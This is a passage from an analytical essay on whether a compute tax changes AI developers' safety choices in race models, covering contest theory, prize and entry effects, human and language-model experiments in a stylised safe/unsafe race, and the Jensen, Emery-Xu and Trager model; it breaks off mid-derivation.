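All these calculations assume that teams find the equilibrium. Experiments can test this assumption and the premise that relative position drives safety choices. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 participants online for the race experiment mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished.

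Participants played in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

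A winning or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

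The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was one step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant (*p* = 0.11) when the analysis left out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the simpler analysis that does not separate these situations, players who were ahead took slightly more risk overall, but that result was not significant at the 5 percent level.

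The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance gives a team its lead, whereas in the experiment a player's position depended entirely on both players' earlier choices. Both players moved at the same speeds, so the gap between them was always half a step for each extra time one of them had chosen Unsafe. A cautious player would therefore tend to be behind because of that caution.

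The experiment also differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model in who bears the risk. A disaster in the model takes everything from everyone, but a setback in the experiment could hit only a player who won or tied. Someone who expected to lose could collect the higher pay from Unsafe moves at no risk, so even players who had given up on catching up had a reason to make them, although the sums were small next to the prize.

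Theory does not always predict that falling behind leads to risk-taking. In the model of races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better than position did. In the simpler analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. These associations don't prove cause, but they suggest a problem for the neutrality argument. If developers copy each other, a tax that makes one of them slightly less or more careful could have a larger effect than its incentives alone would suggest.

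### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven commercial language models and compared 60 sets of moves from each with those of the 340 people. As a group, the models did not act like people, or like each other. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google Gemini models.

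GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but otherwise played little like people. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. The rival's previous move best predicted what people did next, but it had little bearing on GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival's last move, but it took far fewer risks.

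The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Without any special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal arises at least partly because players who choose Unsafe more often move faster and so end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time in every position.

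It isn't clear that the models were reasoning about the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the study may have understood the game better, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small and wasn't one of them. But changing the prompt to describe the boldest executive instead of the most cautious one raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. I would put little weight on these results as evidence about how companies behave.

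The human results are more useful, partly because they show how far people can depart from a model's predictions. Pham and colleagues reconstructed the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han had used to interpret their experiment. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. The model fits better with much more randomness added. If such a large change in risk made no visible difference, people might also not respond to the smaller changes in incentives from a compute tax.

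Neither experiment tested a common slowdown. Fernández Domingos and Han mention a coordinated slowdown only as a subject for future work. Teesside University's description of a project on the same kind of race lists penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements among the measures to study. Slowing both players down in the existing two-player game would be a poor test of the neutrality argument, because whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins, so making every step 20 percent shorter could never change the winner or anyone's payoff. A better test would give players unequal head starts at random and then shrink those head starts in two groups. The gain from an Unsafe move would stay the same in the first group and shrink in proportion in the second. If people behave as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, only the first group should become less careful.

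## Races in which developers choose how much to spend on a fixed prize

Real developers buy much of their capability, so when compute costs more, they might buy less compute, spend more to make up the difference or drop out of the race. The earlier calculations for Alder and Birch excluded these responses by fixing how much each developer spent. But in an important class of races, developers that are free to choose will spend exactly as much, and take exactly as much care, as they did before the tax.

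### Restating the race in dollars

Suppose a unit of compute costs one dollar before the tax and *k* dollars after it. Developer *i* buys *C* units and chooses a safety level *s*, which leaves it with a capability of *C*(1 − *s*). In a ratio contest with exponent *m*, its chance of winning is

$$p_i=\frac{[C_i(1-s_i)]^m}{\sum_j [C_j(1-s_j)]^m}$$

A safe win is worth *V*. A disaster costs the developer a further *D*, whoever causes it, and the developer pays for its compute whatever happens. Its expected payoff is

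$$p_i s_i V-\Big(1-\sum_j p_j s_j\Big)D-kC_i$$

Now describe each developer by its outlay, *x* = *kC*, instead of its compute. Replacing every *C* with *x*/*k* puts the same factor in the top and bottom of the contest rule, where it cancels:

$$p_i=\frac{[x_i(1-s_i)]^m}{\sum_j [x_j(1-s_j)]^m}$$

The last term of the payoff becomes −*x*, so the payoff no longer depends on *k*. If every developer spends the same number of dollars and takes the same care as before the tax, every payoff is unchanged. A developer that could not gain by changing its spending or care before the tax still cannot. The taxed race therefore has the same equilibria as the untaxed one, with the same spending, chances of winning and safety choices, but less compute.

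The proof uses three assumptions, each of which keeps *k* out of one part of the payoff. The race is a ratio contest, so *k* cancels from the odds. The prize is fixed, so *V* does not depend on *k*. A given level of care protects equally well at any amount of compute, so *s* does not depend on *k* either.

The result holds even if developers place different values on winning or get different amounts of capability from a unit of compute. It also covers developers that choose how much to spend at random or know things that their rivals don't. If the race has several equilibria, though, the proof does not show that developers will stay at the same one.

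### A prize of 100

The simplest example is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, whose 1980 model began the literature on rent-seeking contests. In these contests, firms spend money competing for something like a monopoly or a favourable law. In the most common version, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) cites work by Baye and Hoppe that identifies conditions under which innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest.

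Let Alder and Birch be identical for now, leave out precautions, and set the prize at 100. Alder's expected profit is

$$\frac{x_A}{x_A+x_B}\times 100-x_A$$

Alder should keep spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

$$\frac{100\,x_B}{(x_A+x_B)^2}=1$$

Birch faces the same condition with the roles swapped, so each developer spends 25, a quarter of the prize. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 25.

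After a 25 percent tax, 25 dollars buys only 20 units of compute. Alder still has no reason to spend less. An extra dollar now buys only 0.8 of a unit, but Birch also has only 20 units, so each unit adds more to Alder's chance of winning. The dollar still raises that chance by about one percentage point, which is worth one dollar.

This depends on both developers paying the tax. The table compares an equal tax with one that only Alder pays.

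| | No tax | Both pay | Only Alder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's outlay | 25 | 25 | 24.7 |
| Birch's outlay | 25 | 25 | 24.7 |
| Alder's compute | 25 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Birch's compute | 25 | 20 | 24.7 |
| Alder's chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 44.4% |
| Alder's expected profit | 25 | 25 | 19.8 |
| Birch's expected profit | 25 | 25 | 30.9 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |

The result still holds when developers take precautions. With the safety rule from the original story of Alder and Birch, each developer's equilibrium spending is *p*(1 − *p*)*sV*. In a race that lasts a year, Alder will choose to spend $12 billion if a safe win is worth about $70 billion to it, and Birch will choose to spend $8 billion if a safe win is worth about $51 billion to it. The amounts that the story took as given can therefore be equilibrium choices. After the tax, Alder and Birch still spend $12 billion and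 $8 billion and take as much care as before.

### Bankruptcy and winner-takes-all races

Some changes to the contest greatly alter spending without affecting the neutrality of an equal tax. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a case in which contestants borrow the money they spend, and the loser goes bankrupt and doesn't repay it. Losing then costs less, so two identical contestants each spend a third of the prize instead of a quarter. An equal tax would still not change how much they spend, because the payoffs depend only on dollars spent and the odds of winning.

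The race can also be more decisive, with a higher exponent on spending. According to Konrad (2007), in *Strategy in Contests*, *n* identical contestants settle on definite amounts to spend only if the exponent is at most *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two contestants. The exponents from board games, 0.55 to 1.3, are below the limit for two. Above the limit, contestants have to randomize their spending, but *k* still cancels.

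In the extreme case, the biggest spender always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that developers now buy their scores. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because losers pay their bids too. Suppose winning is worth 100 to Alder and 60 to Birch. If Birch always spent the same amount, Alder could spend slightly more and be sure to win, so both vary their spending unpredictably. Konrad's formulas imply that Alder spends 30 on average and Birch 18. Alder wins 70 percent of the time and expects a profit of 40, while Birch expects to break even. With the tax, the same average spending buys 24 and 14.4 units instead of 30 and 18, and nothing else changes.

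Sela and Minchuk (2021), in *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information*, analyse all-pay auctions in which each contestant knows only its own value of winning. The cost of effort can rise faster or slower than effort itself. A tax that multiplies every contestant's cost by the same number reduces effort but, according to their equations, does not change expected profits. For example, if Alder values winning at 80 and knows only that Birch's value could be anything from 0 to 100, Alder spends 32 including tax, wins 80 percent of the time and expects a profit of 32, whatever the tax rate.

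### A tax that costs developers nothing

In the Tullock example, the treasury collects 10, the companies that sell compute receive 40 instead of 50, and neither developer's profit falls. Profits hold steady because developers in this race value compute only for the advantage it gives over a rival, and an equal cut in compute doesn't change that advantage.

Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, derived conditions under which a tax on spending or on realised profits raises revenue without reducing rent-seeking effort or firms' profits. They studied one contest in which the highest bidder wins and another in which a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its share of total spending. For a tax on spending, the restatement in dollars gives three conditions that are together sufficient: every firm pays the same rate, the odds depend only on the ratios between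 firms' outlays, and the tax does not change the prize. Effort here must be measured in dollars spent, because the tax does reduce the amount of compute.

Glazer and Konrad call such taxes "burden-free". They cite a 1987 paper by Yew-Kwang Ng about taxing diamonds and other goods that people value for being expensive. If diamonds are taxed, someone who wants to give a 5,000-dollar ring can still do so by buying one with a smaller stone.

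If this model described the AI industry, developers would have no financial reason to oppose an equal tax, but a strong one to oppose a tax that their rivals escaped. But companies also use compute to serve paying customers, and taxing that use could cut their profits even if the tax didn't change what they expected to earn from the race.

### Who stays in the race

A tax could still change safety choices if it drove some developers out. In this model it does not. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the equilibrium for *n* identical contestants who each pay *c* per unit of effort. With an exponent of 1, each contestant's effort and profit are

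$$C^*=\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^*=\frac{V}{n^2}$$

The price of compute affects how much compute each developer buys but not its expected profit. Suppose the prize is 100, compute costs 1 per unit, and a developer could earn 4 by doing something else. Developers will join until there are five, each spending 16 and expecting a profit of 4. A 25 percent tax reduces each developer's compute from 16 units to 12.8, but its total spending and expected profit stay the same, so a fifth developer still finds it just worthwhile to join.

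This assumes that the tax changes neither the cost of joining nor the return from staying out. If joining also required a fixed 4 units of compute, and the alternative earned nothing, the entry cost would rise from 4 to 5 and the fifth developer would leave. If the alternative were another business that used taxed compute, its return might fall from 4 to 2.7, and a sixth developer would join. These changes in entry would affect safety only slightly in this example. Under the safety rule used for Alder and Birch, five identical developers would each choose a safety level of 0.56, compared with 0.57 if there were four and 0.55 if there were six.

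When developers differ, the weakest may stay out of the race. Corchón shows that who competes depends only on costs relative to the value of winning. Suppose two developers pay 1 per unit of compute, a third pays more, and all three value the prize equally. The third competes only if it pays less than 2. An equal percentage tax raises this limit and the third developer's price by the same percentage, so it does not change whether the third competes. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for contestants who value the prize differently. If two developers would each gain 100 from winning, a third competes only if it would gain more than 50, whatever the price of compute.

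The tax has to be a percentage of the price. A fixed fee of 0.25 per unit would raise prices of 1, 1 and 2 to 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25. The third developer would then pay only 1.8 times as much as the others, so it would enter and win about 5 percent of the time. A fixed fee per chip would therefore help developers that pay more for the same chips.

### Several inputs

Developers also buy data and hire engineers. Suppose a developer always spends a share *a* of its outlay on compute and the rest on other inputs, and capability before precautions is

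$$C^{a}L^{1-a}$$

where *L* is the amount of other inputs. A developer with outlay *x* buys *ax*/*k* units of compute. If other inputs cost one dollar per unit, it also buys (1 − *a*)*x* of those. Its capability is then

$$\left(\frac{ax}{k}\right)^{a}\big((1-a)x\big)^{1-a}=a^a(1-a)^{1-a}\,\frac{x}{k^{a}}$$

If a tax multiplies the price of compute by *k*, and compute is a share *a* of every developer's spending, the tax multiplies the cost of capability by *k* to the power *a*. For example, if compute is 60 percent of spending, a 25 percent tax raises that cost by 14.3 percent for every developer. The tax again leaves safety choices unchanged, but the delay is smaller than it would be if developers spent money only on compute.

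If developers spend different shares of their budgets on compute, the tax favours those that rely on it less. Suppose compute is 70 percent of Alder's spending and 40 percent of Birch's, and they are evenly matched before the tax. Alder's cost of capability rises by 16.9 percent and Birch's by 9.3 percent. With the usual safety rule, Alder's chance of winning falls from 50 to 48.7 percent. Its safety level falls from 0.667 to 0.661, while Birch's rises to 0.672. These changes are very small even with such different shares, and they offset each other, so the probability of disaster stays at almost exactly one third.

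*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) studies contests in which each contestant has its own exponent, which, as explained earlier, also breaks neutrality.

### Difference contests with chosen spending

In a difference contest, restating the race in dollars does not remove *k*, because the same gap in spending now produces a smaller gap in compute.

Suppose compute costs rise with the square of the amount, perhaps because building data centres quickly is expensive. For two identical developers, *C* units cost 0.05*C*² before the tax. The prize is 100, capability equals compute, and the contest's sensitivity is 0.1. As in Konrad's account of contests with additive luck, each developer expands until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. Before the tax, each developer buys 25 units, which cost 31.25. After the tax, each buys 20 units, which cost 25 including tax.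 The odds remain even, but each developer's expected profit rises from 18.75 to 25. An equal tax would benefit both developers because it discourages spending that mostly cancels out.

Now make Birch's compute twice as expensive, at 0.10*C*², and leave everything else the same.

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's compute | 19.8 | 16.8 |
| Birch's compute | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Gap | 9.9 | 8.4 |
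| Alder's chance of winning | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| Alder's expected profit | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Birch's expected profit | 17.4 | 21.3 |

Both developers cut their compute by the same proportion, which shrinks the difference between the two amounts and brings their chances of winning closer to equal. Birch gains from the tax, while Alder loses slightly.

The change in Alder's chance of winning comes from the contest rule, not from rising costs. In a ratio contest with the same costs, Alder would win 58.6 percent of the time both before and after the tax. The example needs rising costs only because, if each extra unit of compute cost the same amount and Birch paid twice Alder's price, one more unit could not be just worth its cost to both developers at once.

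### Budget limits

The neutrality result still holds when a developer has a hard budget limit, as long as the limit is a sum of dollars, even though a developer that has run out of money cannot respond to a higher price. If Birch cannot raise more than 16 in the Tullock contest, Alder's best response is to spend 24, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. The tax does not change what either can spend or how much each dollar adds to its chance of winning, so they still spend 24 and 16.

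The tax is not neutral when a developer's commitment or limit is a fixed quantity of compute. Suppose Birch has 20 dollars but must first use 4 units of compute to serve existing customers. The tax raises the cost of those units from 4 dollars to 5, which leaves Birch 15 dollars for the race instead of 16. Alder's chance of winning rises from 60 to 61.3 percent. Now suppose Birch has plenty of money but only enough electricity for 16 units. Birch pays the tax and keeps all 16 units, while Alder cuts its compute from 24 units to 19.8, so Alder's chance of winning falls from 60 to 55.3 percent.

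## Prizes that change with capability or with the tax

If the prize is fixed, developers in a ratio contest spend the same number of dollars and take the same care under an equal tax as they would without one. But a winner's profit could depend on the industry's total compute use, the cost of serving customers and how soon a rival catches up, all of which a compute tax can change.

### A prize that grows with total compute

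*Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) extends the Tullock contest to prizes that grow with the contestants' combined effort. In one of its examples, a research race, knowledge spills over between firms, so even the losers' spending raises the eventual monopolist's profit. AI developers could be in this position if their methods spread between them, or if each new system leads more businesses to buy AI from any developer.

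Suppose *n* identical developers compete for a prize of *vY*<sup>*g*</sup>, where *Y* is their total compute and *g*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the prize responds to it. Leaving precautions aside, a developer that buys *C* units expects a profit of

$$\frac{C}{Y}\,vY^{g}-kC$$

In equilibrium, each developer has a share 1/*n* of the total and the last unit it buys only just pays for itself, which gives

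$$vY^{g-1}\left(1-\frac{1-g}{n}\right)=k\quad\Rightarrow\quad Y=\left[\frac{v(n-1+g)}{nk}\right]^{1/(1-g)}$$

At *g* = 0, the prize is fixed and a 25 percent tax cuts compute by 20 percent, as before. At *g* = 0.5, total compute is proportional to 1/*k*², so the same tax cuts it by 36 percent. The prize falls by 20 percent, and so does spending, because developers always spend the same fraction of the prize.

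Chung works through the case of two contestants and a prize of 2√*Y*. They buy 2.25 units in total and compete for a prize of 3, so each expects a profit of 0.375. With the tax, they would buy 1.44 units in total and compete for a prize of 2.4. Each would expect a profit of 0.30, so the tax would now leave them worse off. However, Chung also shows that contestants in this kind of contest spend too much from society's point of view. Counting the tax revenue and ignoring disasters, the tax would raise the total gain from 0.75 to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

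The effect is much weaker if most of the prize is fixed. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2013) describes a linear version of Chung's contest. If the prize is 100 plus 0.2 for each unit of total compute, a 25 percent tax cuts two developers' compute by 24 percent but the prize by less than 3 percent, from 112.5 to 109.5.

These calculations apply to a race that ends on a fixed date, when everyone has less capability because of the tax. If the race instead ends when someone reaches a fixed level of capability, the tax delays the winner's system but doesn't make it any less capable, so the prize need not shrink.

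### When a smaller prize changes safety

A smaller prize gives a developer less to gain by winning, but also less to lose in a disaster. Which effect is larger depends on the disaster loss, *D*. This loss is in addition to the forgone prize and includes any business the developer would have kept after losing the race.

Suppose that one developer's carelessness endangers everyone, whoever wins. If *q* is the probability of disaster and *p* is the developer's chance of winning, its expected payoff before paying for compute is

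$$(1-q)\,pV-qD$$

A small rise in *p* is worth (1 − *q*)*V* per unit, while a small rise in *q* costs *pV* + *D* per unit. If *n* developers are evenly matched and *q* is small, the extra probability of disaster that a developer will accept per unit of extra winning probability is therefore about

$$\frac{V}{V/n+D}$$

With two developers and a disaster loss *D* of 100, a fall in the prize from 100 to 80 lowers this number from 0.67 to 0.57, so developers will take less risk to get ahead. If *D* is zero, the number is 2 whatever the prize is worth.

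The safety rule for Alder and Birch gives a similar result, although only the winner's carelessness matters there. For two identical developers, the equilibrium level of care satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=2\left(1+\frac{D}{V}\right)$$

With no disaster loss, care is 0.67 at any prize. With a disaster loss of 100, a fall in the prize from 100 to 80 raises care from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers the probability of disaster from 20 to 18 percent.

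How much care developers take depends only on the ratio of the disaster loss to the prize, so Jensen and colleagues can set the prize to 1 in their model without losing generality. If the prize shrinks by a fifth, the disaster loss and the price of compute both rise by 25 percent in the model's units.

The effect is larger in Gan's model. Three labs compete for a prize worth three times the business that each would keep if it lost, so the prize is half of the industry's total value. A catastrophe would destroy everything. When Gan lowers the prize's share to a quarter, which means cutting the prize by two-thirds, the labs reduce capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Gan doesn't report the effect of a 20 percent smaller prize, but the published calibration implies a research share between 25 and 50 percent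 and a probability of catastrophe between 66 and 75 percent. The labs' safety share is fixed, so the risk falls only because they slow down.

A developer that can lose only the prize might still respond to its size if precautions made the prize smaller. Suppose the prize grows with the square root of the developers' total *capability*, after precautions have used some of it up. Two identical developers then choose a safety level of 0.57 instead of 0.67, because extra care reduces both the prize and the chance of winning it. The tax still does not change their safety choice, because *k* does not appear in the solution. If the prize were linear in capability, the tax would make developers slightly more careful, because less of the prize would depend on capability.

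The disaster loss can be negative, because a company has to pay its fixed debts whether it wins or loses, but not if a disaster destroys it. If each of two developers owes 20 and has no other business to lose, *D* is −20. A fall in the prize from 100 to 80 then raises the extra risk that a developer will accept from 3.3 to 4. The debts take up a larger share of its expected winnings, so surviving is worth less to it.

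This possibility is plausible. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes billions of dollars for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.) In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the commitments at roughly $800 billion. It is hard to know whether they outweigh the value of the business Anthropic would keep after losing a race. The people who run a company could also lose their own lives, which pushes *D* back up.

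Fixed needs can also make developers spend more on the race when the prize shrinks. *Contests with general preferences* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2016) studies contestants who share a prize and don't value every extra dollar equally. In one of its examples, each contestant needs a minimum amount and values each additional gain above it less. If two contestants each need 20 and value the part of their share above 20 by its square root, cutting the prize from 75 to 60 raises each one's effort by about 6 percent.

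### Taxing customer service

A compute tax would apply to the chips used to train new models and, unless lawmakers exempted them, the chips used to run models for customers. Some proposals would tax only the use by customers. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on the tokens that AI companies bill to customers, partly because it would avoid distorting AI development. In a race model, though, customers' payments are part of the prize that developers compete for.

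Suppose the winner earns 180 in revenue and spends 80 on compute to serve its customers. A 25 percent tax adds 20 to that bill. If prices and sales stay the same, the winner's profit falls from 100 to 80.

The winner would probably pass some of the tax on. For a monopolist whose only cost is compute, and whose customers respond to price with a constant elasticity η, the tax multiplies profit by

$$k^{1-\eta}$$

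An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by about 2 percent. A 25 percent tax then cuts profit by 20 percent, compared with only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 1.1. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that the short-run elasticity of demand for tokens is just above 1. However, a monopolist facing an elasticity of 1.1 would charge 11 times its costs. A winner that still had rivals, or expected customers to find substitutes over time, would charge less and might lose much more of its profit to the tax.

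The prize also depends on what losers earn from their customers, because it is the difference between a winner's profit and a loser's, and an equal tax raises both companies' costs. Suppose a loser would have 100 in revenue and spend 80 on compute to serve its customers, leaving a profit of 20, while a winner would make 100 in profit. If the tax lowers the winner's profit to 80 and the loser's to zero, the difference is still 80, so the tax has eliminated the loser's profit without reducing the prize.

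Enmity, from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, makes the consequence easy to calculate. If a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, enmity is the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the winner's profit:

$$e=\frac{V}{V+D}$$

In this example, the tax raises enmity from 0.8 (80/100) to 1 (80/80). In a two-team race without information and with a capability spread of 1, the safety level falls from 0.625 to 0.5. A tax on customer service can therefore make developers less careful. If the loser's 20 came from something untaxed, the tax would instead reduce the winner's lead in profit from 80 to 60, enmity would fall to 0.75 and safety would rise to 0.67.

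A tax on the winner's profit lowers enmity only if the losers benefit from the revenue. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and that remains true if a tax of a fifth leaves the winner with 80 instead of 100. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses an equivalent case, in which the winner donates part of its profit to good causes. If the donation is a fifth of the profit and every developer values those causes as highly as its own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.8 and safety rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If developers value a donated dollar at 50 cents, safety rises to only 0.56, and if they place no value on the donations, it doesn't rise at all. Companies probably value most public spending far less than their own profits, so this effect is likely to be small.

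### How long a lead lasts

A tax can also make winning more valuable. Suppose the first developer to reach some capability earns 25 a month until a rival catches up four months later, for a prize of 100. If a tax slows every developer by a fifth, the rival takes five months to close the same gap, and the prize rises to 125. With two developers and a disaster loss of 100, the extra risk each will accept rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

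This requires the tax to lengthen the gap between arrival dates. As shown earlier, it does so if compute is constant over time, but if every developer's compute doubles every six months, the lead still lasts four months. The tax also can't extend a lead that ends because the rival copies the leader's methods or hires its staff.

The gain from a longer lead and the loss from a tax on serving customers can cancel out. If the tax lengthens the lead from four months to five but cuts the leader's monthly profit from 25 to 20, total profit over the lead is 100 both before and after the tax.

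The table compares these effects for two identical developers under the safety rule for Alder and Birch. The prize and the disaster loss each start at 100, and the tax is 25 percent.

| What the tax does | Prize | Disaster loss | Care | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes neither | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| Reduces total compute, and the prize grows with its square root | 82 | 100 | 0.82 | 18.4% |
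| Takes a fifth of the prize | 80 | 100 | 0.82 | 18.2% |
| Takes a fifth of the prize and of the business a loser would keep | 80 | 80 | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| Takes a fifth of the business a loser would keep | 100 | 80 | 0.78 | 21.7% |
| Makes the lead last 25 percent longer | 125 | 100 | 0.78 | 21.7% |

(In the second row, the prize falls to 82 instead of 80 because greater care makes a safe win more likely, so developers buy slightly more compute.)

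None of the changes moves the probability of disaster by more than two percentage points. Gan's results suggest that the effect could be larger if developers responded by changing their speed. The direction of the effect depends on whether the tax reduces the prize by a larger percentage than it reduces everything else a developer could lose.

### What AI companies earn from

Evidence suggests that AI companies earn money from being ahead and also from having capable systems, whether or not they are ahead. According to Anthropic's share filing, as Gan reports, demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's capacity. When customers want more than the leading companies can supply, a company in second place can still sell a good system. A loser would therefore keep a more valuable business, which raises the disaster loss.

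On the other hand, customers who can leave at any time may do so when a rival releases something better, which fits a prize that lasts only until someone catches up. But they can switch only if the rival has enough spare compute to serve them.

Companies' use of compute suggests that they care a great deal about future systems. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes free users and internal work as well as research, so it overstates how much Anthropic spends on the race. Estimates that Gan cites for OpenAI show the opposite trend, with research and development falling from about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Heavy research spending also doesn't show that a company wants to be *first*, because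 a better system would attract more customers even without a race.

Mowshowitz finds more direct evidence in Anthropic's filing. In this reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That sounds like a race with a large prize for coming first. But companies that sell shares have reasons both to advertise their ambitions and to warn investors about risks, so the claim is weak evidence of the prize's size.

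Gan's figure for the value of a head start cannot settle the matter either. Gan chose it so that the labs in the model would spend half their compute on research, rather than measuring it. For a given discount rate and number of labs, that target determines only the *product* of the prize's share of the industry's value and how strongly the odds of winning it depend on arriving early, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed fits the target as well as a small one that depends strongly on it.

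The timing of the tax may therefore matter more than the size of the prize. A developer earns today's customer revenue whether or not it later wins, so most of that revenue counts toward the disaster loss. A temporary tax on all compute would reduce that revenue, but would not affect the winner's later profits if the tax ended before the winner collected them. By itself, this would make developers somewhat less careful. A tax only on research and development, like the one felipecalerof proposes, would not reduce customer revenue.

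## Safety produced with the same taxed compute

The analysis so far assumes that a given precaution protects equally well however much compute is behind it. But much safety work, including automated tests, training against attacks and models that monitor other models, runs on the same chips as capability research. A compute tax makes this work more expensive. It also leaves developers with less capable systems, which may be easier to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager built a model in which these two effects compete.

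### Performance, safety and two kinds of disaster risk

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, the model's word for capability, and safety. Performance *p* depends on the compute spent on it, *X<sub>p</sub>*, and safety *s* depends on both uses:

$$p=BX_p^{\beta}\qquad\qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *s* is the odds against a disaster, not a share between 0 and 1 as before, so *s* = 4 means four to one, or an 80 percent chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive safety work and performance work are. One percent more safety compute raises the odds by about α percent, and one percent more performance compute raises performance by about β percent.

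The remaining number, θ, describes how capability affects danger. If θ is 1, a system with twice the performance has half the odds of being safe for the same safety work. If θ is 0, capability does not affect those odds. Jensen and colleagues also allow negative values, which might suit products that sell only if they are safe, and they give self-driving cars as an example.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so the race is a ratio contest. Payoffs have the same form as in the fixed-prize race, with a prize, a disaster loss and a compute cost. In the paper's base case, every developer can independently cause a disaster, so the probability of a safe outcome is the product of all the developers' chances of being safe. In the alternative case, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the probability is the winner's chance of being safe, *s*/(1 + *s*). If two developers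 each have four-to-one odds of being safe (*s* = 4), the probability of a safe outcome is 64 percent in the base case and 80 percent in the alternative.

### The condition on θ

According to the paper's Claim 1, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely for identical developers if and only if

$$\theta>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Jensen and colleagues tested this claim numerically but did not prove it. They wrote a program that adjusts each developer's spending in response to its rivals' until no developer wants to change, and they accepted the claim because it held for all of the many combinations of parameter values they tried. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model, "not strict mathematical results".

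According to one sentence in their introduction, safety rises with the price if safety responds more strongly to spending on safety than to spending on performance. In terms of the sizes of the two responses, this means α > θβ, which is the reverse of Claim 1. The equations support Claim 1, as does Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. The abstract's shorthand, that performance must scale faster than safety, is also easy to misread, because if θ is 0, a higher price reduces safety however quickly performance grows with compute.

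### The tax as a change in safety productivity

Restating the race in dollars, as for the fixed prize, shows where the condition comes from. Let *x<sub>s</sub>* and *x<sub>p</sub>* be a developer's outlays on safety and performance, with compute again costing one dollar per unit before the tax. The tax divides everyone's performance by *k*<sup>β</sup>, which cancels in the contest. In the safety equation it does not cancel:

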